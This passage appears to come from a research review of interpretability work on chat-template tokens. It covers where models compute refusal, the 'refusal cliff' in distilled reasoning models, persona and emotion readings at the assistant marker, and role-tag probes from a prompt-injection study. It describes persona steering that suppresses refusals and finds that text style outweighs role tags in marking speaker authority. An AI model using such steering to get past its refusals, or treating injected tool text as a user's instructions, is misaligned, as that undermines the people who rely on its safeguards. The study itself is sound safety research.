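The last row is the best-known result and the least secure. Weng and colleagues measured the instruction-tuned models at the answer boundary of a chat template and the base models at the final input token, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and format. In a control with six pairs, they gave both models in each pair the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured at the final colon. The MLPs' net writing was still higher after post-training in all six pairs, but the final quarter's share rose in only two and fell in four. The median share was about 29% in the base models and 33% in the instruction-tuned ones.

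So post-training reliably strengthens the writing, but how concentrated it is in the last layers seems to depend largely on the chat format. The control also matters for the specificity test for a scratch register, because an ordinary colon can have much of the same effect as an assistant header. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs' total was 6.2 at the colon and 12.3 with the chat template.

The logit lens may also make refusal appear to happen later than it does. It can detect a refusal only once the vector resembles the output vectors of particular words, which usually happens late for any word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracked the word "sorry" in 17 refusals by Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18 and in all of them by layer 23. According to the paper, this doesn't show where refusal is determined.

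### Linking attention to the MLPs

None of this shows that the information in attention's output causes the MLPs' writing. To test the link, Weng and colleagues intervened on both at the answer boundary. They ran a harmless prompt but replaced the attention outputs in a few selected layers with those from its harmful partner. They then repeated the run and also restored the original MLP outputs in a few selected layers, mostly later ones. If $S$ is the final refusal score in each run, the share of the effect that restoring the MLPs removes is

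$$\frac{S_{\text{attention replaced}} - S_{\text{MLPs also restored}}}{S_{\text{attention replaced}} - S_{\text{unchanged}}}.$$

The last three columns give the number of refusals among 100 harmless prompts, with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Share of effect removed | Unchanged | Attention replaced | MLPs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
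| Qwen3.5 9B | 19% | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the four models, replacing attention's output made the model refuse more harmless requests, and restoring the MLPs undid most of the increase. In Qwen3.5 9B, replacing attention's output did not change the number of refusals.

Restoring any later output might weaken the effect, so Weng and colleagues also tried restoring attention in the same later layers. They used new prompts and the three models in which the method had worked. Restoring attention removed 19% of the effect in Gemma and increased the effect in the other two models, while restoring the MLPs removed between 27% and 83%. The choice of layers mattered less in some models, such as Gemma, where restoring a random set of later MLPs removed 74% of the effect, compared with 82% for the selected set.

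This is good evidence for a pathway from attention to the MLPs at a single position. Like the patching by Leong and colleagues, it doesn't show whether attention brings in a judgement of harm, a decision to refuse or just the topic from the earlier tokens.

### Reasoning models

A refusal can become fixed at many points in the long reasoning before a model's answer. Weng and colleagues took measurements from six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the assistant header, the start of the reasoning, three points within it, and the answer boundary.

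The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak at all three points within the reasoning and did not build up, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the answer boundary. With reasoning switched off, the median there was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention. In two of the models, Weng and colleagues tried four lists of refusal and compliance words, including lists derived from each model's own answers, and the jump appeared with all four.

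The timing of the jump is limited evidence of when refusal is determined. In the middle of the reasoning, the next word is seldom the start of a refusal or an answer, so the output's preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" should be only slightly stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, if at all. The scores add up to that difference, so their total will usually be small there, even if the model's refusal is already determined.

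Harmfulness followed a different pattern. Probes could detect it at every point, but they did best at the structural markers and worst inside the reasoning. Weng and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens also have to represent the content of the task, which dilutes the signal. Another, simpler reason may be that the word at a given point in the reasoning differs between prompts, as it does at the last instruction token, and this adds noise.

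In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared harmful requests that Qwen3 4B refused with harmful requests that it answered. This isolates refusal better than comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. With reasoning off, the two groups separated in the later layers, particularly at the end-of-turn token and inside the empty reasoning block. With reasoning on, the groups overlapped inside the reasoning, but Yan and colleagues averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could have hidden a signal at a few of them.

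They also found attention heads that focus on the empty block when the model is about to produce its first word. Removing these heads lowered the refusal signal more than removing random heads did, as expected if the model stores information at the block and reads it back. But the stored information may not be a decision. The refused requests may have been more blatant, in which case the tokens could hold a judgement of how harmful each request is.

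### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite timeline. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the prompt and the reasoning to get a refusal score. In reasoning models with poor safety records, such as the ones DeepSeek distilled from R1 (smaller models trained on R1's reasoning), the score rose and then stayed level through the reasoning. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Safer models, including Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop, and in some the score rose.

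Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse while they reason, and that something suppresses the intention at the end. To find the cause, they took each attention head's output at the drop, set the other heads in the layer to zero, and scored the result with the probe:

$$s_{i,h} = W^\top \Delta h_{i,h} + b,$$

where $\Delta h_{i,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $i$ adds to the residual stream. A small number of heads pushed the score down strongly. Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads.

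The two distilled models gave harmful answers to about 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set, and ablating 3% of the heads reduced that rate to below 10%. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but this is weak evidence because Yin and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on that same score. The fall in harmful answers is a more independent test, though they describe no comparison with randomly chosen heads. They also warn that ablation can harm other abilities and that removing many heads may make the output collapse.

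### Can the probe measure refusal during reasoning?

The case for a suppressed intention depends on the plateau, which comes from applying the probe where it was not trained. Yin and colleagues trained it only on last-layer vectors from the final token of the template that closes the reasoning, using harmful requests that the model refused as positive examples and harmless requests that it answered as negative ones. As with the standard refusal direction, harmfulness, refusal and the first word of the answer all predict the label.

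During the reasoning, the subject cue can be present without the first-word cue. In a passage about explosives, for example, the subject is harmful but each token precedes an ordinary word. If the probe responds partly to the subject, it will give high scores throughout the reasoning in both safe and unsafe models. At the closing template, the first-word cue returns, so the score stays high if the model is about to refuse and drops if it is about to answer. That would produce the plateau, the cliff, and the absence of a cliff in safer models, without any intention to refuse during the reasoning.

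The probe's accuracy of over 95% applies to the final position, so it doesn't settle the matter. Work on other probes gives reason for doubt.

- *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict models' final answers to multiple-choice questions from single reasoning tokens. Linear probes did little better than chance, while probes that pooled many tokens worked.
- In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes for whether a model recognises a test did best at the assistant header, and deeper in the reasoning they fell to near chance on two of four benchmarks.
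- Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on base models and found that they still worked in distilled reasoning models. But they flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

A direct check would be to run Yin and colleagues' probe on harmless requests about dangerous subjects, such as the history of explosives. A high plateau on those requests would mean that the probe is responding to the subject.

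*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied a third measure to some of the same distilled models and found the drop at yet another point, the first token of the reasoning, long before the end. The measure used refusal vectors from each model's instruction-tuned relative, whose refusals often begin with "I". The distilled models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, so the drop may partly reflect their usual opening words. One of the models had a similar drop on harmless prompts.

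Still, the first token of the reasoning affects safety. Making it "Safety" cut the rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Do the two timelines conflict?

Weng and colleagues found little refusal writing during the reasoning and a jump at the end, while Yin and colleagues found a high refusal score during the reasoning and a drop at the end. These results are compatible because the two studies used different measures and mostly different models.

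| Measure | Models | During the reasoning | At the answer boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probe (Weng and colleagues) | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | above chance | clearer |
| MLP refusal writing (Weng and colleagues) | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | weak | strong |
| Refusal probe (Yin and colleagues) | safer models | high | stays high or rises |
| Refusal probe (Yin and colleagues) | less safe models | high | drops |

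The refusal probe and the writing score agree at the answer boundary. Qwen3 models mostly refuse plainly harmful requests, and both measures are high. In the distilled models that comply, the refusal probe is low, and the writing score should also be low, though Weng and colleagues did not test those models. During the reasoning, the refusal probe behaves more like a harmfulness probe than a measure of upcoming refusal words. The simplest reading of both papers is that the models continue to represent harm while they reason, and that at the answer boundary this representation either leads to a refusal or doesn't.

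This reading doesn't explain one of Yin and colleagues' results. When they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. So the reasoning seems to move these models towards compliance, perhaps because a model that has written a long draft of an answer is more likely to continue with one. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one distilled model depends on the written reasoning as well as on the internal state.

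### Repairing models with few examples

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training data. They measured how far each example's refusal score fell from the plateau to the end of the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model only on the examples with the largest drop. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, first for the distilled Llama 8B model and then for the distilled Qwen 7B model.

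| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% |
| Chosen by the cliff | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |

The paper gives the share of the data as 1.7% in its abstract and 1.3% in its introduction. The abstract's figure is right, since 700 out of 40,000 examples is 1.75%.

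The repair is impressive for so little data, and it reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions slightly less than training on the full set did. But the comparison methods all used at least eight times as many examples, and none of them was a random sample of 700, so it is unclear how much the cliff contributes. Safety training may need few examples, which would make sense if it mostly has to change the first words of the answer. The selection rule would also work if the plateau measured harm, because a large drop would then identify harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are obvious candidates for safety training.

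### A stored decision or a fresh one

The patching by Leong and colleagues did not show whether the closing template tokens hold a decision to refuse or only information about the request. If they hold a decision, the model only has to read it at the answer boundary; otherwise, it has to compute the refusal there.

The split between attention and the MLPs suggests that the refusal decision is made at the boundary rather than read from earlier tokens. In the Qwen models with reasoning off, the MLPs produced the preference for refusal words, while attention's net contribution was slightly negative. If attention were carrying over a finished decision, one might expect its output to favour those words directly. However, a stored decision might not be encoded as a word. Attention could deliver a signal that means "refuse", which the MLPs then translate into "I" or "Sorry".

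Refusal scores at earlier template tokens can't detect such a signal. In Qwen3 14B with reasoning off, the MLPs' total was about 0.1 at the assistant header and 18.3 at the answer boundary. The token after the header is a fixed marker that opens the reasoning block, so the score at the header would be low even if the refusal were already determined. The separation Yan and colleagues found at the end-of-turn token is better evidence for an early decision, though a graded judgement of harm would also explain it.

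Reasoning models offer a cleaner test because they produce so much text between the template tokens and the answer. A researcher could let the model finish its reasoning, keep that text and its cached keys and values, and replace only the cached state at the end-of-turn token and assistant header. The replacement should come from a request with a similar subject and level of harm on which the model made the opposite choice. If the answer changed, the computation at the answer boundary would depend on a decision made before the reasoning began. If only a replacement from a harmless request changed the answer, the template tokens would more likely represent the request's harmfulness.

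With reasoning off, Weng and colleagues replaced attention's output at the boundary, which raised Gemma 4's refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. After reasoning, a similar replacement raised them only from 8 to 9. This is weak evidence that once a model has written out its reasoning, the template tokens before it have less influence on whether the model refuses. The selected layers differed between the two settings, and the other layers could still attend to the original text.

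## Assistant persona and tone at the assistant marker

The assistant marker is a natural place for a chat model to prepare the character it will reply as and a tone that suits the user's message, because the marker names the character and comes after the whole message. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, emotional content at the end of this marker predicts the reply's tone better than emotional content in the user's message does. In a small Gemma model, much of what chat training changes reaches the reply through the template tokens.

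The assistant persona is nearly the same in every conversation, so a constant signal at the marker could trigger it. Tone depends on the message, so it is a better candidate for something the model temporarily stores there. There is fairly good evidence that the marker's state varies with tone, but this evidence doesn't show that the model uses that state later in the reply.

### Emotion readings before the reply

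In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

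$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}.$$

They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the readings. An emotion reading is the projection of a token's vector onto $v_e$, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues mark the speakers in their prompts with "Human" and "Assistant", each followed by a colon. The colon after "Assistant" is the last token before the reply. To find out whose emotion the readings at that colon reflect, they wrote eight messages that should call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. In another, the user dismisses weeks of sharp chest pains.

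The readings at the colon were only weakly correlated with those near the end of the user's message ($r = 0.11$), so the colon readings don't simply reflect the user's emotion. The reading for "loving" rose at the colon in all eight cases, even when the user was complaining about the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues then let the model continue each prompt for 20 tokens and averaged the readings across the continuation. Readings at the colon correlated with these averages at $r = 0.87$, and readings from the user's message at $r = 0.59$. They conclude that the colon holds prepared emotional content that carries over into the reply.

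### How much depends on the message

The correlation of 0.87 may overstate how much the readings at the colon depend on the particular message. Each data point seems to pair one prompt with one emotion, so the correlation also reflects differences between emotions that are the same for every prompt. If "loving" read 4 and "angry" read 1 for all eight prompts, both at the colon and in the replies, the pooled correlation would be 1 even though the readings at the colon would not distinguish one prompt from another. The rise in "loving" across all eight prompts suggests that part of the real correlation comes from these constant differences. Calculating a separate correlation for each emotion would remove their effect, although eight prompts are very few for that.

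The three correlations also fit together awkwardly. If they came from the same data points, the share of variance in the reply's readings that the two earlier readings jointly explain would be

$$R^2 = \frac{0.87^2 + 0.59^2 - 2(0.11)(0.87)(0.59)}{1 - 0.11^2} \approx 1.00.$$

A perfect prediction is implausible, so the 0.11 probably comes from a different set of emotions or a different token. The paper describes the token in the user's message as a full stop, but all eight messages end with "What do you think?". If the measurement was taken at the full stop before that question, the model had not yet processed the request for its opinion, which would put the user's side at a disadvantage.

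Two pairs of nearly identical prompts give better evidence that the colon's state varies with the message. In one pair, a user reports taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. In the late layers, the reading for "terrified" was clearly higher at the colon after the dangerous dose. In the other pair, a user planning an anniversary party says the marriage has been "good" or "hard" lately, and the reading for "happy" was higher at the colon after "good". The marker is the same within each pair, so a constant reading there can't explain these differences.

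### The first word and the rest of the reply

The colon is the last token before the reply, so the model also uses the colon's final vector to predict the reply's first word. The emotion vectors are themselves associated with particular words. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector for "sad", it favoured tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". A high reading at the colon could therefore partly reflect the model predicting an emotional word.

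The eight replies give some reason to think that the vector encodes more than a prediction of the first word. Six begin with "I" and two with "That's", but their tone ranges from concern about the savings to delight that honey never spoils, so the chosen first word carries little of the tone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the vector also has to encode how likely every other first word was. "Sorry" might have been a close second for one message and very unlikely for another.

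More seriously, the correlation doesn't show whether later tokens use the colon's state at all. The user's message influences both that state and the reply. The correlation would be just as high if the model inferred the tone again from the message as it wrote, or continued in the tone of its own opening words. With only 20 tokens, the opening words have a lot of influence. The reply about the cryptocurrency starts with "I'm concerned about this decision", which sets the tone almost at once.

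Sofroniew and colleagues showed that emotion vectors can affect behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs of activities, then rated each activity from those choices, as chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This supports reading the vectors as emotion concepts that the model uses. But they added the vectors at the tokens that described the activities, so the result isn't evidence about the colon.

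### Local emotions and lasting moods

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the readings reflect the emotion that matters at the current point in the text or in the phrase about to come. They found no sign that the Assistant has a mood that stays active in the residual stream from token to token. (They also stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.)

They looked for such a mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion is stated in advance but may be hidden or unrelated to what the character says next. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out dialogues it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that scored highest had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the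 training dialogues.

The model could write the tone once at the marker and later read it from the key-value cache only when needed, so a scratch register doesn't require a mood that is active at every token. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves mention that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, might exist only implicitly in the keys and values.

There is evidence that the model can retrieve an emotion from somewhere earlier in the text. In each of 16 scenarios, two people have different emotions. When later text refers back to one of them, for instance as "her", the reading for that person's emotion rises in the later layers while the other's stays low. This doesn't show that the model retrieves the Assistant's tone from the assistant marker.

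### What chat training adds at template tokens

A different approach is to compare a chat model with the base model it came from and ask where the differences are. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 using a crosscoder. This is a separate network that learns a dictionary of features, where each feature is a direction that is active on only a few tokens. A feature has one strength at each token, $f_j$, but two directions, one for each model:

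$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If the base model has no use for a feature, the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right),$$

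which is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the base model's direction has vanished. They call a feature chat-only if its score is at least 0.9.

The usual way of training a crosscoder makes many features look chat-only when they aren't, because its penalty on the length of the directions can remove a direction that the base model uses. It yielded 3,176 chat-only features, and a follow-up check rejected about two thirds of them. Training that keeps only the strongest features in each batch yielded 134, and the check rejected one. The features from this method include several for different kinds of refusal, one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about the model's own experiences and preferences, which is strongest when the questions are about Gemma itself.

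About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activity there. This is consistent with chat training adding new content at the markers. But a feature that only signals the end of a user's message would also be chat-only and active on template tokens, even though it holds no information about what the message says.

To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They ran a conversation through both up to layer 13 of 26. At each template token they kept the chat model's vector, and at every other token they used the base model's. They then ran the chat model's remaining layers on this mixture and compared the hybrid's prediction for the next token, $p$, with the ordinary chat model's prediction, $q$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

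$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

averaged over the tokens of the response. It is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the chat model gave two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the hybrid gave them 50% each, the divergence would be 0.51.

| Positions with the chat model's vectors | Full response | Tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 1.69 |
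| Template tokens only | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the figures that Minder and colleagues report for the difference between the base and chat models, which appear to be the results of the hybrid with nothing restored. The last row is zero by definition. Restoring the template tokens closes about half of the gap over the full response and 70% of it over the nine early tokens. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-scoring features at all positions closes the same amount or slightly less.

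This experiment avoids much of the last-position problem. Minder and colleagues left out the first token of the response because the hybrid predicts it from a template token, where it has the chat model's own vector and would match the chat model's prediction almost automatically. The hybrid predicts every later token from a position that holds a base-model vector, so the restored vectors can help only if later positions attend to them. The response text is also fixed in advance, so the hybrid can't benefit from choosing a better first word. The result is good evidence that a chat model's later layers rely on what earlier layers put at the template tokens.

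The result is much weaker evidence about what the restored vectors contain. The restored tokens include the opening markers, which can't contain anything about the user's first message. And the base model has had no chat training, so its vectors at the markers may be unlike what the chat model's later layers normally receive. The restored vectors might just supply a constant that means "this is a chat, and the assistant is speaking". Replacing each marker's chat vector with its average over many conversations, as Sun and colleagues did for massive activations, would test this. If the divergence stayed at 0.239, the markers would be supplying a constant. Restoring the same number of ordinary tokens near the end of the message would show how much of the benefit is specific to the template.

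Minder and colleagues ran this template experiment on one small model at one layer. Half of the difference remains over the full response, so much of chat training's effect occurs at ordinary tokens.

### A persona measured over whole replies

The best-known measurement of persona doesn't use the marker. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B instructions to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five different versions of the instructions. They kept the answers in which it actually took on the role and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the reply. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average when it answers as itself and the mean of the $R$ character averages:

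$$v = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mu_r.$$

This direction closely matches the main way the characters differ. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant's end, and bards, hermits and ghosts are near the other.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked the average position of each reply along the axis. The models stayed close to their usual Assistant position during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

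The assistant marker is identical in every turn, so this drift would be hard to explain if the marker alone fixed the persona. The model's state at the marker could still change as the conversation grows, and the drift might begin there. An average over a whole reply can't show whether it does, but measuring the axis at the marker and then at successive points in the reply would help.

Lu and colleagues also found that a numerical summary of the latest user message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but poorly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). They infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. That would fit with Sofroniew and colleagues' local emotions, and it would mean that the model recomputes its persona in each turn.

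The two figures don't settle this. If the position depended only on the latest message, and positions in successive turns had a correlation of $\rho$, then in a simple linear model the latest message could explain at most $(1-\rho)/2$ of the variance in the change. With $\rho = 0.8$, that limit is 0.10, so the low figure is consistent with their reading. But it is also consistent with a persona that persists. Messages in a therapy-like conversation resemble one another, so any one of them can indicate the kind of conversation, which may be enough to predict a position that the model reached several turns earlier. Placing the same final message after different histories would distinguish the two explanations.

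Some evidence suggests that a model's persona in one turn affects the next. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the role instructions stayed in the context, so the model could have read them again in the second turn without having stored a persona.

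### Assistant behaviour in base models

Two experiments suggest that a base model already has most of what it needs to produce the assistant persona before chat training. This is evidence against the idea that the persona depends on information that chat training teaches the model to store at the marker.

Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis from chat models to the corresponding base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They then gave the base models sentence openings such as "My job is to", with no conversation around them. Steering towards the Assistant end of the axis made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. So the axis already has much of its meaning before chat training and in text without a template. They think chat training later adds other associations, such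 as being an AI.

The forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* kept the weights of the base version of Qwen3 4B fixed and trained vectors to add to the model's internal state, one for each of its 36 layers, or three per layer in the better versions. The vectors contain between 92,000 and 276,000 trained numbers, compared with the model's 4 billion parameters. With them added, the base model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant, and ended its turns properly much more often than before. In one of the better versions, it typically managed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages as well.

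The evaluation was small, with 25 tasks scored by another AI model, and the author found that the scores didn't always match how well the versions worked in use. The base model had also probably seen many conversations with AI assistants in its training data. That matters little here, because the relevant finding is that vectors that are the same for every input are apparently enough to make a base model act as an assistant for a while.

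A role marker could have the same effect by supplying a constant to every later token that attends to it. If so, the marker would matter to the persona but still fail the variation test for a scratch register. The comparison with the trained vectors isn't exact, because they act at every layer whether or not later tokens attend to a marker many turns back. A constant also can't explain why the model sounds worried about 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and relaxed about 1,000, since that difference has to come from the message.

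### Does persona affect refusal?

Role-play instructions can affect refusal. Lu and colleagues report that prompting a model to play a character who would go along with harmful requests greatly increased its rate of harmful answers, and that steering towards the Assistant's end of the axis lowered it. They steered at every token, and also capped activations along the axis at every token to limit drift, so neither result is specific to the marker.

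Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measure persona at the last token of the prompt in all their experiments. They use persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and others published in 2025, in which each vector represents a character trait such as sycophancy. To compute a vector, Zhong and Li instruct the model to show a trait in some prompts and its opposite in others, keep the answers that follow the instruction, and take the difference between the average internal states for the two groups. The method can also use the first token of the reply or an average over the whole reply.

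In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector for a compliant persona at a late layer made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The vector was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it wasn't simply that direction reversed. Removing the persona component at or soon after that layer brought back most of the refusals, but removing a random direction did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal in its earlier layers, and that the persona determines in the later layers whether the model expresses it.

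Their design can't fully support this. In Llama, removing the component worked best at the layer where they had added the vector, so the removal largely undid the intervention. Removing it at an earlier layer had almost no effect, but it couldn't have had much because the vector was added later. The late band of layers they identify therefore depends partly on where they chose to add the vector. Much of the output with the persona vector was also incoherent (more than half in Llama), so fewer refusals did not always mean more compliance.

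The experiment shows that a strong push along a persona direction can suppress refusal. Testing whether refusal normally depends on that direction requires removing it from an unsteered model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) did this in OLMo 3, using a persona direction as one of its controls. Removing the persona direction changed the model's decision on one of 100 requests. Removing random directions changed none, and removing a direction linked to the model's own judgement of the request changed twelve. This was a different model with a different persona direction, so the result doesn't refute Zhong and Li. It suggests that persona has little to do with ordinary refusals, even if an unusual persona can override them.

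### Testing whether the reply reads the marker

The easiest way to improve the study of Claude would be to take the readings one token earlier, at the word "Assistant". A colon always follows that word, so if readings there predicted the reply's tone equally well, the reply's first word would not explain the result. In Llama 3, the equivalent position is the word "assistant" inside the header, three positions before the first token of the reply.

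This would remove the first-word problem but still leave open whether the reply uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the marker's state while keeping the opening of the reply fixed. The Tylenol prompts suit this test because they differ only in the dose. The researcher would run both versions and force both replies to begin with the same neutral words. In the safe-dose run, the researcher would then replace the cached keys and values at "Assistant" and the colon with those from the dangerous-dose run. Before letting the model continue, the researcher would have to reprocess the fixed opening words with their attention to the marker blocked, so that they couldn't pass on the new information.

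If the rest of the reply turned from reassurance to alarm, later tokens would have to depend on either the tone or the underlying judgement of danger represented at the marker. Swapping only the component along the vector for "terrified" would help show which one matters. Making the same swap at the question mark that ends the user's message would test whether the effect is specific to the marker, and checking again after several hundred tokens would test whether it lasts.

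A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the dose is still in the user's message and the model may attend more to the number there than to a summary of it. The researcher could then repeat the swap with the user's message hidden from the reply. If the marker's state affected the tone only when the message was hidden, the marker would hold usable information that the model doesn't normally depend on.

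## Role tags, speaker identity and instruction following

Besides the assistant header, a chat template has role tags that mark the system prompt, the user's message and any tool output. Developers rely on these tags to tell the model who wrote a passage and how much authority the passage has. In the models that researchers have examined, a tag leaves a detectable signal in the model's representation of the text inside it, but the style of that text has a larger effect on how the model represents the speaker. Tags can still change what a model does with a passage. There is little evidence that models store their current instructions at template tokens, partly because few studies of instruction following have looked there.

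### Training a probe on tags alone

A probe trained on ordinary conversations can't show what the tags do, because tags and style nearly always go together. Text in user tags tends to contain questions, and text in reasoning tags tends to contain planning, so the probe could learn to detect either the tags or the style.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoid this with role probes. They took 250 passages of web text that weren't written as instructions or chat, and put each passage in five kinds of tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave about 1,250 training sequences per model, with passages of up to 1,024 tokens. They then trained a linear probe to predict the role $r$ from the vector $h$ of a single token:

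$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}.$$

The probe receives only tokens from the passage, not the tags. Each passage appears once under every label, so the probe can't infer the label from the words. When a template makes some text start later in the sequence, random filler evens out the positions.

The probes were accurate on web text they hadn't been trained on. So a role marker affects the tokens that follow it, much as an image delimiter tags the tokens of its image.

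### When style and tags conflict

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one pair of user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored for its original role.

| Tags | Reasoning | User's messages | Assistant's answers |
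|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything in user tags | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, even though the probes had learned only from tags. In the last row, the reasoning scored only 2% for the user role, despite being in user tags.

To see how this can happen, suppose that the tag and the style each add a part to the token's vector, $\tau$ and $s$. The probe's log-odds for user over tool are then

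$$\log \frac{P(\text{user} \mid h)}{P(\text{tool} \mid h)} = (w_{\text{user}} - w_{\text{tool}}) \cdot (\tau + s) + \text{other terms}.$$

In the probe's training data, $s$ is the same under every tag, so training does not push the probe either to respond to it or to ignore it. A response to style could therefore be an accident of which weights training found. That is unlikely here, because each style raised the score for its own role in four models. The models probably learned to represent tags and style along the same directions because the two match in nearly all of their chat training.

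The larger test used 200 conversations with messages from real users. Ye and colleagues scored the users' text twice, once inside user tags and once with the whole conversation wrapped in tool tags, and compared the scores.

| Model | User score, user tags | Tool score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
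| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If tags determined the speaker, user scores inside tool tags would be close to zero. Text in the assistant's style was at least as resistant to the tags, scoring 85% to 98% for the assistant role inside tool tags.

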